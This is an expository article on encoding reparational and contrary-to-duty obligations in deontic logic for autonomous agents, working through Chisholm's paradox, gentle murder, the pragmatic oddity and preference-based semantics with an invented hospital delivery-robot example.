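# Encoding norms with reparational obligations for autonomous agents

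## What a reparational obligation is and what an agent must do with it

A reparational obligation is a duty to respond to the breach of another duty. People who hurt a friend owe an apology, and a company that collects personal data unlawfully may have to destroy it. Such duties are common in law, manners and workplace rules, so anyone who wants software or a robot to follow human rules will eventually have to write them in a form that a machine can check. Computer scientists have long used deontic logic for this, the branch of logic concerned with obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern symbolic form in 1951.

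### Norms and hard constraints

The basic notation has three operators. O p reads "it is obligatory that p", P p reads "it is permitted that p", and F p reads "it is forbidden that p", where p is any statement, such as "you return the car by noon". One operator is enough to define the other two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) shows. With O as the starting point:

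- P p = ¬O¬p (something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)
- F p = O¬p (something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

If neither p nor its opposite is obligatory, p is optional. Permission in this sense is the absence of a contrary duty. Statutes often grant permission in a stronger sense, by lifting a prohibition that would otherwise hold, as when a court order authorises the police to search a house. Such a circumstance is an exception to the prohibition, so the search is not a violation.

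O closely resembles □, the operator for "it is necessary that", and the two definitions above have exact counterparts for possibility and impossibility. The difference is that whatever is necessary is also true, whereas people sometimes fail to do what they ought. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) illustrates this with a car and a stop sign. If an engineer writes the traffic rule as "in every accessible world, the car stops", that is equivalent to "there is no accessible world in which the car does not stop", so the model cannot represent a car that runs the sign.

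Database designers face the same choice, which Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum describe in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* as one between hard and soft constraints. One hard constraint is that a person's age never decreases, so a record of someone growing younger is a mistake. One soft constraint is that a borrower returns a library book within three weeks. Borrowers do keep books too long, and recording this is one of a library system's main functions. The paper's logic therefore has a violation marker, V, which becomes true when a borrower fails to return the book in time. A further rule obliges the borrower to pay $2 if V is true.

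A soft constraint also continues to apply after it is violated. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, contrast it with the rule of thumb that birds fly. If Tweety turns out not to fly, we drop the conclusion that Tweety flies, but it would be odd to say that a murder cancels the murderer's duty not to kill. They add that a norm nobody could break, such as a duty either to kill or not to kill, gives no one a reason to act. A norm is therefore a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, and that people can break without its ceasing to apply.

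### Who has to do what after a breach

Sometimes the duty after a breach is only to limit the damage. Shea-Blymyer discusses regulations for holiday cottages that forbid fences but require any fence that does exist to be white. Painting the fence white reduces the harm without removing the fence or compensating the neighbours. In other cases the violator must undo or compensate for what they did, and in others somebody else must act, by punishing the violator or at least objecting.

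Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, separate repair from punishment using the example of littering on a plaza. The prohibition on littering applies to a person from the moment they enter the plaza until they leave. A litterer repairs the violation by picking up the rubbish. Littering also activates a separate norm, which imposes a fine only if the litterer has not picked up the rubbish within a set number of time steps. A bystander who sees the littering must call out the litterer before leaving the plaza, and if they keep quiet, another person must call out the silent bystander. Mellema and Dignum call these duties of onlookers meta-norms. In their logic, a meta-norm has the same form as a norm for the violator, except that it activates for those who see a violation rather than those who caused it.

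The broadest term for duties of this kind is contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning an obligation that applies if another obligation, called the primary one, is not fulfilled. That failure may still lie in the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the everyday example that if she will not keep her promise to him, she ought to call him. She can call before she has broken the promise. The cottage rule about white fences is a legal example.

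A reparational obligation is a contrary-to-duty obligation that only an actual violation can trigger and whose purpose is to respond to that violation. An everyday example is the obligation to apologize to a friend you have hurt. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, give Article 20 of the Act as a legal example. It requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaches the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

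Some reparational obligations are compensatory, meaning that fulfilling them counts as making up for the violation. The obligation to pay a fine on an overdue book is an example if the library treats the matter as settled once the fine is paid. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) gives a legal example, a fictional Privacy Act modelled on Australian law. The Act forbids collecting personal information unless a court order authorises it, but accepts as a defence that the collector destroyed the illegally collected information before accessing it.

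Governatori uses the same Act to show why the trigger has to be the violation and not just the deed. Compare two versions of the duty to destroy:

- collect → O destroy
- (F collect ∧ collect) → O destroy

The shorter formula would require an organisation to destroy any information it had gathered, even if a court had ordered the collection. The longer formula applies only where the information was collected despite a prohibition. Governatori also allows for norms that have this form but whose fulfilment does not legally compensate for anything. Whether a duty is compensatory therefore depends on the legal system or institution behind it, and cannot be determined from the rule's form.

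### A delivery robot and five requirements

Take an invented case. A hospital has a delivery robot that moves medicines around the wards on a cart, and three rules govern it:

1. The robot must not leave its medicine cart unattended.
2. If it does leave the cart unattended, it must alert staff at once.
3. If it does not alert staff, it must file a report before the shift ends.

Suppose also that the hospital accepts a prompt alert as making up for the unattended cart, and a report as making up for the missing alert. A shift can then go four ways, from best to worst: the robot stays with the cart; it leaves and raises the alert; it leaves, raises no alert and files the report; or it leaves and does neither. Any ward nurse could rank these outcomes, but a formal encoding must provide five things to produce the same ranking.

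1. It must detect the violation. Something like the library's marker V has to become true when the cart stands unattended, and it has to stay false when a nurse has taken charge of the cart, because then the robot may go.
2. It must keep the primary duty in view. Walking away does not end the duty to stay, so a robot that has wandered off still has a reason to turn round, and if it returns and leaves again it commits a second violation. Mellema and Dignum go further and make the record permanent: in their logic a violation, once true, is true at every later moment, and a separate marker records that the violator has repaired it.
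3. It must derive the secondary duty. From "if the cart is unattended, the robot ought to alert staff" and the fact that the cart is unattended, the robot has to arrive at the plain conclusion that it ought to alert staff now. Logicians call the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one detachment, and factual detachment when a fact supplies the condition.
4. It must rank repaired conduct above unrepaired conduct. The robot that leaves and raises the alert has done better than the one that leaves and keeps silent.
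5. It must not make violation plus repair as good as compliance. Otherwise the robot may as well abandon the cart whenever an alert costs it less than waiting.

One can test detachment on a running agent. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) did so in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using an agent that learns from rewards. Its primary duty was to act so that it would reach a checkpoint at the next step with probability at least 0.7. They forced it to move north, away from the checkpoint, and then checked that in the new state it had a different duty, to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 so that it could try again. The hard part is finding a logic that allows detachment without causing problems elsewhere. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm used four harmless-looking sentences about a man who ought to help his neighbours to show that the most obvious formalisation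 leads to a contradiction.

The agent needs a ranking because repair does not restore the ideal. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of a rule against keeping dogs and a rule that anyone who has a dog must have a fence. A household with a dog is in breach whether or not it has a fence. If the logic has only two grades, ideal and not ideal, dog-owning households with and without a fence get the same grade, and the fence rule makes no difference. At least three grades are necessary, and the robot's rules require four.

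Not everyone would accept that violation plus repair must always be worse than compliance. In *Explaining Compensatory Duties*, Bedke (2010) argues that duties of compensation derive from a single wide-scope duty not to harm or to compensate, rather than from breaches of a duty not to harm. If we read that duty as satisfied by doing either, a person who harms and then compensates has met it in full. That may be the right account of some private wrongs, but it fits the medicine cart badly, since an alert does not bring back tablets that a visitor has already taken.

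It is also easy to write a plain "or" by accident. In classical logic, "stay, or if you do not stay, raise the alert" is equivalent to "stay or raise the alert", which loses the preference for staying. To avoid this problem, Governatori and Rotolo built a connective for chains of reparation in which the order of the options matters. Governatori calls the intermediate status weak compliance: someone has committed violations but has compensated for every one of them, and the conduct is still legal, though less ideal than if no violation had happened.

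The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nine requirements that José Carmo and Andrew Jones intended for logics of contrary-to-duty obligation in general. They overlap with the five above in that the logic must be able to represent that a violation has occurred, and must yield both what ideally ought to be the case and what ought to be done in the actual situation. Other items are formal conditions, such as that the formulas are consistent and that none of them follows from the rest. No item requires repaired conduct to rank above unrepaired conduct or below compliance. A robot needs that ranking to choose between actions, though someone who only wants to know which duties hold can perhaps do without it.

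A formalism for obligations can work without reparational ones. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, a logic of actions and their effects, and gives a method for reasoning about them, but it leaves marking violations and the duties they trigger to future work.

### Traces and temporal operators

"At once" and "before the shift ends" are about time, and O, P and F have no means of expressing it. The usual tool is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which engineers use to verify hardware and software. Its formulas describe a trace, the sequence of states that a system passes through. Here is a trace for the robot:

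- state 0: the robot is with the cart
- state 1: the cart stands unattended (left)
- state 2: the robot is back and alerts staff (alert)
- state 3 and every state after it: the shift is over (end)

A formula is true of a trace if it is true at the first state, here state 0. LTL has five common operators:

| Formula | Reading | On this trace |
|---|---|---|
| X left | *next*: at the next state the cart is unattended | true, because of state 1 |
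| G ¬left | *always*: the cart is never unattended | false, because of state 1 |
| F alert | *eventually*: the robot alerts staff now or later | true, because of state 2 |
| ¬end U report | *until*: a report comes, and the shift does not end before it does | false, there is no report |
| ¬alert W left | *weak until*: there is no alert unless the cart has been left first | true |

Until and weak until differ only when the awaited event never happens. If the robot neither leaves the cart nor raises an alert during a shift, "¬alert W left" is true and "¬alert U left" is false, because U requires the robot to leave at some point. The letter F is ambiguous, since deontic logicians use it for "forbidden" and temporal logicians use it for "eventually". Writing a prohibition as O¬p avoids the confusion.

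Operators can be combined. G(left → X alert) means that whenever the cart is unattended, an alert follows at the next state, which is a fair rendering of "at once". The trace above satisfies this formula but makes "¬end U report" false. The robot has still done nothing wrong by filing no report, because it raised the alert and the report never fell due. None of these formulas contains the operator O. G ¬left is false of a trace on which the robot abandons the cart, just as "this person's age never decreases" would be false of a faulty database, and the formula by itself does not distinguish the robot's violation from the database's error.

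## Why a simple "ought" operator fails after a violation

Most deontic logicians start from standard deontic logic, which defines the "ought" operator O in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory in that world happens. O p ("p is obligatory") is true in a world if p holds in all of its ideal worlds, and P p ("p is permitted") is true if p holds in at least one of them. A world need not be one of its own ideal worlds, so the logic can represent a car that runs a stop sign. The car stops in every ideal world but not in the actual one.

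On top of ordinary propositional logic, the system has two axioms and a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- D: ¬(O p ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is O p.

Axiom D amounts to assuming that every world has at least one ideal world. If Op and O¬p were both true, every ideal world would contain both p and ¬p, so there could be no ideal worlds. Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory. Few people defend that as a fact about duty, but the rule keeps O within a well-studied family of modal logics.

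K and necessitation together have two consequences that matter after a violation:

- Inheritance: if p logically implies q, then O p implies O q. Necessitation gives O(p → q), and K does the rest.
- Aggregation: O p and O q together imply O(p ∧ q).

Inheritance looks suspicious even when nobody has done anything wrong. If you ought to mail a letter, inheritance implies that you ought to mail it or burn it, and you could fulfil that second obligation by burning it. This is Ross's paradox, one of several puzzles that have led some logicians to reject inheritance.

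### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's sentences about helping the neighbours run as follows:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the other three. A good formalisation should preserve both properties. Write g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", and keep each "ought" where the English has it. The four sentences then become the first four lines of a short derivation:

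1. O g
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g
5. O g → O t (from 2, by K)
6. O t (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. O t ∧ O¬t (from 6 and 7), which contradicts D

The obvious suspect is the position of O, which stands outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. There are four ways to place it, and Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, find that none of them works:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
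|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | inconsistent |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | consistent, but sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O t | ¬g → O¬t | consistent, but sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | consistent, but 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

This is because classical logic makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Jones does not go, so g → O t is true, but so is g → O¬t. In the ideal worlds Jones always goes, so ¬g → ¬t is true in all of them, but so is ¬g → t. Sentence 2 therefore adds something only if O stands outside the conditional, and sentence 3 only if O stands inside it. The only combination that meets both conditions is inconsistent.

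The same thing happens if a programmer writes the hospital robot's alert rule as O(unattended → alert). The duty not to leave the cart unattended implies both this rule and O(unattended → ¬alert), so the rule gives the robot no information about alerts. Writing it as unattended → O alert is better, and this version is consistent with the primary duty and the fact that the cart is unattended. But if the hospital then adds a sensible rule against false alarms, O(¬unattended → ¬alert), the rules and the facts contradict each other again.

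A violation marker like the library's V does not help by itself. The logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently defined obligation through such a marker. In Anderson's version, O p means that, necessarily, if p fails then V is true. If V is avoidable, this definition yields every theorem of standard deontic logic, including those used in Chisholm's derivation.

Another option is to drop D, which anyone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas may want to do anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is not enough. The conflict O t ∧ O¬t still follows, although Jones's story does not seem to contain a dilemma. In this logic, one such conflict also makes everything obligatory. Since ¬t implies t → r for any r, O¬t gives O(t → r) by inheritance, and O t then gives O r by K.

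To stop this, a logic that tolerates conflicts has to weaken something else, such as inheritance, aggregation or the classical treatment of contradictions. This can block some ordinary reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has made two incompatible promises, and who also ought to visit Tom and ought to give him a letter if they visit. In many conflict-tolerant logics, it no longer follows that they ought to give Tom the letter, even though the letter has nothing to do with the promises. Newer "adaptive" logics suspend the troublesome principles only for the obligations in conflict.

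### Gentle murder

James Forrester's paradox of gentle murder, published in 1984, needs no counterpart of Chisholm's sentence 2. The law forbids Smith to murder Jones, and adds that if he does murder Jones, he must do so gently. Smith then murders Jones. Let "gentle" stand for "Smith murders Jones gently":

1. O¬murder (the law)
2. murder → O gentle (the law)
3. murder (the facts)
4. O gentle (from 2 and 3)
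5. gentle → murder (whoever murders gently murders)
6. O gentle → O murder (from 5, by inheritance)
7. O murder (from 4 and 6), which contradicts line 1 by D

The argument needs only the two laws, the fact, standard deontic logic and line 5. In *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, Robinson (1986) calls line 5 a principle for adverbial detachment.

One common reply is that the argument gets the scope of "ought" wrong. The simpler of two versions of this reply moves O outside the conditional, so that the second law becomes O(murder → gentle). This removes the contradiction, but the law now adds nothing to the ban on murder, because O(murder → gentle) already follows from O¬murder. So does O(murder → ¬gentle), which requires any murder to be brutal.

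Sinnott-Armstrong (1985) gives a better version in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, treating the murder as an event and reading the law as "if there is an event in which Smith murders Jones, that event ought to be gentle". The "ought" covers only the gentleness, so it does not oblige Smith to murder Jones, and line 6 does not apply.

The scope reply works when the secondary duty concerns the manner of the violation. It would also work for the holiday cottages, where any fence ought to be white. It fails when the secondary duty calls for a separate act, as most reparational obligations do. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) gives a variant in which Jones ought neither to eat fast food for dinner nor to go to McDonald's. If he does eat fast food, he ought to go to McDonald's, and he does eat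 fast food. The first rule implies that he ought not to go to McDonald's, while the second rule and the fact that he eats fast food imply that he ought to. The scope reply can't resolve this conflict because there is no adverb for it to apply to.

Rejecting inheritance would also block line 6, and Forrester was suspicious of that principle. But the derivation of Chisholm's older paradox doesn't use inheritance, so the paradox would still arise in a logic that keeps K and D without it.

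### Two ways to detach a duty

Both paradoxes depend on detachment. To discuss it without deciding where O belongs, logicians write O(q | p) for "if p, it ought to be that q". There are two rules for reaching O q from it:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer O q.
- Deontic detachment: from O p and O(q | p), infer O q.

If O stands inside an ordinary conditional, factual detachment holds and deontic detachment does not. If O stands outside, deontic detachment holds, because it is then just axiom K, and factual detachment does not. A logic that allows both rules for every conditional duty gives Jones conflicting duties in Chisholm's example. Deontic detachment applied to sentences 1 and 2 implies that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while factual detachment applied to sentences 3 and 4 implies that he ought not to. The new notation does not prevent this conflict,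 and Loewer and Belzer conclude that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can contain both rules.

Those who give up deontic detachment argue that sentence 2 describes what Jones should do in the ideal case. Jones is not going, and if he tells his neighbours that he is, they may stop looking for other help. Sentences 1 and 2 imply only that he ideally ought to tell them. Keeping factual detachment also suits an agent that has just broken a rule and needs to know what to do next.

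The gentle murder case is a problem for unrestricted factual detachment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out, this position implies that someone has a duty to murder gently merely because they will commit a murder, even while they could still refrain. It is hard to accept that people can acquire a duty to do something terrible because they are about to do something worse.

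The opposite camp gives up factual detachment. It argues that breaking one duty does not release you from others that depend on it. If Jones must help, and must tell his neighbours if he helps, then he must tell them even if he decides to stay at home. Many logics in this camp rank the non-ideal worlds as well as the ideal ones, and make O(q | p) true if q holds in the best worlds where p holds. Factual detachment then fails, because what is best given a violation need not be best overall.

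It is hard to say what purpose a conditional duty serves if its condition can come true without creating an actual duty. Loewer and Belzer raise this objection to a system by the philosopher David Lewis. In their version of Chisholm's story, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and ought to call ahead if she buys it. In Lewis's system, "Arabella ought to buy a ticket" means that she buys one in the most ideal worlds. Her own world may be far from ideal, so this may not determine what she actually ought to do.

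Loewer and Belzer also criticize the opposite approach. A system by Azizah al-Hibri keeps factual detachment and drops deontic detachment, which implies that Arabella never had a duty to call. Loewer and Belzer think that she had this duty until it was certain that she would not visit, and that from then on she had a duty not to call.

A related compromise allows factual detachment only when p is unalterable. Smith can still spare Jones, so he has no duty to murder gently. This restriction works well for duties that arise after a violation, such as an apology. Chisholm's own example is harder, because people usually announce a visit before they set out. When Jones picks up the phone, he can still go, so the restricted rule does not yet require him to keep quiet. Under deontic detachment, he ought to announce a visit he is not going to make. By the time he can no longer go, it is too late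 to announce the visit.

The same conflict also arises in versions where nobody acts. One, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, concerns a neighbourhood where there ought to be no dogs and, if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs, and there are dogs. The dogs and signs are present at the same time, so the conflict doesn't depend on one coming before the other.

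Another way to keep both conclusions is to use two kinds of "ought". José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal from actual obligations. In their logic, someone who has decided to break a promise ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but actually ought to apologise. These obligations don't contradict each other, since D only rules out a clash between obligations of the same kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind should guide action. If both should, no one could follow both.

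A simpler version of the idea uses O₁ for primary duties and O₂ for secondary ones. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that further fallback duties would need O₃, O₄ and so on. The hospital robot already needs O₃. They also point out that whether a duty counts as primary can depend on which other rules are in the set.

The dispute between the two camps is unresolved. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* (1995), a dissertation from the University of Georgia, argues that neither camp can justify discarding the rule it discards. There is more agreement that the form of the conditional is at fault. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, trace the problem to combining a one-place "ought" with the classical arrow. They want a two-place operator that can distinguish degrees of ideality.

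### Keeping a promise and apologising for breaking it

Even a consistent encoding can have absurd consequences. Suppose you promised to meet a friend on Friday and help her with something, and you do not turn up. Let k stand for "you keep your promise" and a for "you apologise for not keeping it":

1. O k (you ought to keep your promise)
2. ¬k → O a (if you do not, you ought to apologise)
3. ¬k (you do not keep it)
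4. O a (from 2 and 3)
5. O(k ∧ a) (from 1 and 4, by aggregation)

Line 5 obliges you to keep your promise and also apologise for not keeping it, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity. Each duty is reasonable by itself. O k holds because breaking a norm does not cancel it, and O a holds because you broke it. The logic combines them because it has only one set of ideal worlds. You keep the promise and apologise in all of those worlds, so in each one you apologise for something you have not done.

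The derivation never uses D, so dropping that axiom makes no difference. Replacing the classical arrow with a stricter one does not help either. Pigozzi and van der Torre try putting "necessarily" in front of each conditional in a Chisholm set. This makes the formulas consistent and independent, but in their example, where Jones should avoid fast food but should go to McDonald's if he eats it, the ideal Jones goes to McDonald's without eating fast food.

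For the robot, the corresponding conclusion is O(¬unattended ∧ alert), a duty to stay with the cart while alerting staff that it is unattended. A planner that tried to meet all its obligations together would therefore stay with the cart and send a false alarm. One solution, from rule-based logics, is not to combine a duty with a second duty that arises only when the first is violated.

### Testing the encodings with a theorem prover

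A person can check four formulas by hand, but a real code of rules may have hundreds. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, therefore used a theorem prover called Hyper. They first translated standard deontic logic into a description logic, a language for describing categories and the relations between them. Using a relation r from each world to its ideal worlds, they translated O p as the statement that p holds in all of those ideal worlds. Axiom D became the statement that every world has at least one ideal world. They then translated the result into clauses that Hyper can process.

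Hyper can test consistency directly by trying to construct a situation in which all the formulas are true. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the set is inconsistent. To test whether a formula was independent of the others, the researchers replaced it with its negation. If the new set was inconsistent, the original formula followed from the others.

Their test case was a Chisholm-style set about a person who ought not to steal but does. If the person steals, they ought to be punished for stealing, and if they do not steal, they ought not to be. With s for "steals" and p for "is punished", the three encodings they examined share O¬s and s and differ in the two conditionals:

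| If the person steals | If the person does not steal | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| s → O p | O(¬s → ¬p) | inconsistent |
| O(s → p) | O(¬s → ¬p) | consistent, but the first conditional follows from O¬s |
| s → O p | ¬s → O¬p | consistent, but the second conditional follows from s |

Hyper took 0.03 seconds to show that the first encoding is inconsistent, or about 1.7 seconds including the translation into clauses. Pellet, a reasoner for description logics, took 2.3 seconds. Logicians had already worked out these findings by hand, so the experiment is valuable because it shows that a machine can do this quickly and without supervision.

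Furbach and colleagues favour the third encoding because it is consistent and gives both conditionals the same form, but it leads to the pragmatic oddity. The theft yields O p, and together with O¬s this gives O(¬s ∧ p), so in every ideal world the person does not steal and is punished for stealing. Neither of Hyper's two tests would detect this, since the formulas are consistent and the oddity does not involve redundancy. Someone would have to think of the unwanted conclusion and use the prover to check whether it follows.

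The same paper applies the method to two hospital robots, one that can end a patient's life support and one that can delay pain medication. Hyper found that, of four ethical codes, only the one that forbids both acts guarantees the best outcome. This guarantee covers only the ideal worlds, in which both robots obey, and none of the four codes has a rule for a robot that has already disobeyed.

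## Ranking situations that are all less than ideal

Standard deontic logic only separates ideal worlds from the rest, so it cannot treat one breach as worse than another. In 1969 the philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds instead. The aim, in his words, quoted by Pigozzi and van der Torre, is to "make the best out of the sad circumstances".

David Lewis, Lennart Åqvist and others turned the proposal into a family of logics. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, give the definitions for the weakest of Åqvist's systems, called E:

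- best(A) is the set of worlds where A is true and no better world makes A true.
- O(B | A) is true if B holds in every world in best(A).

A plain duty O B is the special case in which A is a tautology, so B must hold in the best of all worlds. System E places no conditions on the relation "better than", not even transitivity, and stronger systems add such conditions. Ciabattoni and colleagues also prove that checking whether a formula is valid in E is no harder than in classical propositional logic.

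### The robot's four worlds

Let u stand for "the cart is unattended" and a for "the robot alerts staff". Leave the report aside for now, and keep the hospital's rule against false alarms. The worlds then rank as follows:

| Rank | World | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬u ∧ ¬a | stays with the cart and sends no alert |
| 2 | ¬u ∧ a | stays with the cart and sends a false alarm |
| 3 | u ∧ a | leaves the cart and alerts staff |
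| 4 | u ∧ ¬a | leaves the cart and keeps quiet |

Before anything goes wrong, rank 1 determines the robot's duties. O¬u and O¬a are both true, so the robot ought to stay with the cart and ought not to raise an alert. Once it has left, only ranks 3 and 4 are relevant. Rank 3 is the better of the two, so O(a | u) is true, which means that the robot ought to alert staff given that the cart is unattended.

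O¬a and O(a | u) do not contradict each other, because they describe the best worlds in two different sets. They would if O¬a implied O(¬a | u), but a duty in this logic may not hold once a condition is added. O(¬a | u) is false, so the alert rule now has content, which it lacked when O applied to an ordinary conditional as a whole. The best world contains no alert, so this logic also avoids the pragmatic oddity, in which the robot has a duty to stay while reporting that it has left.

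The same definition handles gentle murder. The best worlds contain no murder, and among the worlds with a murder, the best are those where it is gentle. Further fallback duties require only a finer ranking. For example, the hospital's third rule splits rank 4 into a world where the robot files a report and a worse one where it does not.

### What the ranking leaves out

The robot has now left the cart, so u is true. O(a | u) is also true, but O a is false because the best world overall is still rank 1. Factual detachment is therefore invalid in this logic, although deontic detachment is valid. The ranking is the same from every world, so O¬a remains true, and a controller that acted on unconditional duties would keep the robot quiet.

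Van der Torre and Tan handle this by treating a fact as an update that deletes every world where the fact is false. If we delete ranks 1 and 2, O a becomes true, as it should. But O¬u also becomes false, and O u becomes true, since the cart is unattended in both remaining worlds. The duty to stay is therefore lost when we need it to show that the robot broke a rule, a problem logicians call drowning.

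System E has a similar problem even without deletion. O(A | A) is one of its axioms, so given that the cart is unattended, it ought to be unattended. This is harmless if O(B | A) only describes the best worlds where A is true, but it is a poor instruction for a robot that could still return to the cart.

A ranking also handles exceptions badly. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty: you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you ought to. If one of the best worlds contained asparagus, it would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, so you would eat with your fingers in it. But under the general rule, you don't eat with your fingers in any of the best worlds. So none of them contains asparagus, and it follows in the logic that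 nobody ought to serve you any. By the same reasoning, if the robot ought to stay with its cart unless a nurse orders it away, the nurse ought never to give that order.

Parent fixes this by ranking worlds separately by how good and how normal they are. In the goodness ranking, an agent who complies with a specific duty does not count as violating the general duty it overrides. Eating asparagus with your fingers is then as good as having no asparagus and not eating with your fingers. The normality ranking is meant to keep the general ban on eating with fingers from being lost ("drowning") because of this exception.

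### Carmo and Jones on actual and ideal duties

José Carmo and Andrew Jones wanted a duty the agent can act on without losing the primary one. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, give a compact statement of their logic. Each world has a set of actual versions, which are the worlds still open given what has been settled, and a larger set of potential versions, which also includes what might have been. A function called ob lists, for any set of worlds taken as a context, what is obligatory in that context. There are then two kinds of unconditional duty:

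- B is actually obligatory if ob lists B for the actual versions and B is false in at least one of them.
- B is ideally obligatory if ob lists B for the potential versions and B is false in at least one of them.

The second half of each definition makes something a duty only if the agent could fail to do it. This removes the supposed duty to leave an unattended cart unattended.

Suppose it is settled that the cart is unattended. The actual versions are the worlds ranked 3 and 4, and the potential versions are all four worlds. The robot actually ought to alert staff, and ideally ought to have stayed and sent no alert. So factual detachment works, provided the condition is settled and the robot can still either fulfil or violate the duty.

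Usually other facts are settled as well, such as which ward the cart is in, and the alert rule must still apply in this narrower context. Carmo and Jones ensure this with their condition 5(e), under which whatever is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible. Most of the problems since then have come from this condition, although it sounds harmless.

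The first objection came from Kjos-Hanssen (2016), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, a student paper that dates from 1996. Carmo and Jones responded by weakening a different condition, on combining duties. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, then derived an absurd result without using that condition at all. Take any proposition that has nothing to do with the cart, such as "the lights are on":

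1. The robot ought to stay (the primary duty).
2. It ought to stay in the narrower context "it stays or the lights are off", because staying is still possible there (by 5(e)).
3. In the context of all worlds, it ought to be that the robot stays or the lights are on. Another condition, 5(d), turns a duty in a narrow context into this kind of "either we are outside the context or the duty is met" in a wider one.
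4. This is still possible if the robot leaves, so it is still obligatory then (by 5(e) again).
5. If the robot leaves, "it stays or the lights are on" amounts to "the lights are on". So if the robot leaves, the lights ought to be on.

The same steps show that the lights ought to be off. Benzmüller and colleagues describe the logic as immune to the well-known contrary-to-duty paradoxes, and they translated it into higher-order logic so that existing theorem provers can use it. Their version includes all three conditions used in the derivation, so a prover running it would derive these same conclusions.

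Carmo and Jones revised the system again in 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026) finds in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* that a smaller version of the problem remains. In the example, a student ought to get an A rather than a B, and a C rather than a D. If an A is not possible, the revised system implies that the student ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

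The hospital's rules have exactly this structure. Call the robot's four options stay, alert, report and nothing, where "report" means leaving, raising no alert and filing the report:

1. Given stay or alert, it ought to be stay. Given report or nothing, it ought to be report.
2. So "stay or report" is obligatory in both of these contexts, and therefore in the two combined.
3. Once the robot has left, "stay or report" is still possible, because it can report. By 5(e) it is still obligatory.
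4. Staying is no longer an option, so the robot ought to report.

A robot that has just left its cart would thus have a duty to skip the alert and write a report later. The rule that it must alert staff still holds, so the robot cannot fulfil both duties. Kjos-Hanssen checked the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The same paper proves that the conditions of the strongest version of the 1997 system rule out the robot's four ranks. Apart from two trivial cases, each of that version's finite models contains one forbidden world and a single duty to avoid it.

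With a plain ranking, step 3 fails because the best option for a robot that has left is the alert, so "stay or report" is no longer obligatory. Kjos-Hanssen suggests replacing 5(e) with a principle that fits such a ranking and relaxes the old ideal only when no open world meets it. That principle can still carry the alert rule into a narrower context if one of the rule's best worlds remains open. It also brings back a ranking of worlds, although Carmo and Jones had argued that what is settled is the key to these problems and that no ranking is needed. Their own conditions, at least, have led to unintended duties that a plain ranking avoids.

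### Building the ranking from preferences

Somebody still has to write the ranking down. Three propositions give eight worlds, and twenty give more than a million. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, avoids this by storing only preferences about one proposition at a time, such as "red wine if we eat meat, white if we eat fish, other things being equal". *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* treats each obligation as a preference of this kind. The robot's are:

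- Prefer ¬u to u.
- If ¬u, prefer ¬a to a.
- If u, prefer a to ¬a.

Each preference compares worlds that differ in only one proposition. The second puts staying quietly above staying with a false alarm. The first puts staying with a false alarm above leaving with an alert, and it applies here because both worlds include an alert. The third puts leaving with an alert above leaving quietly. Together, they give the ranking in the table.

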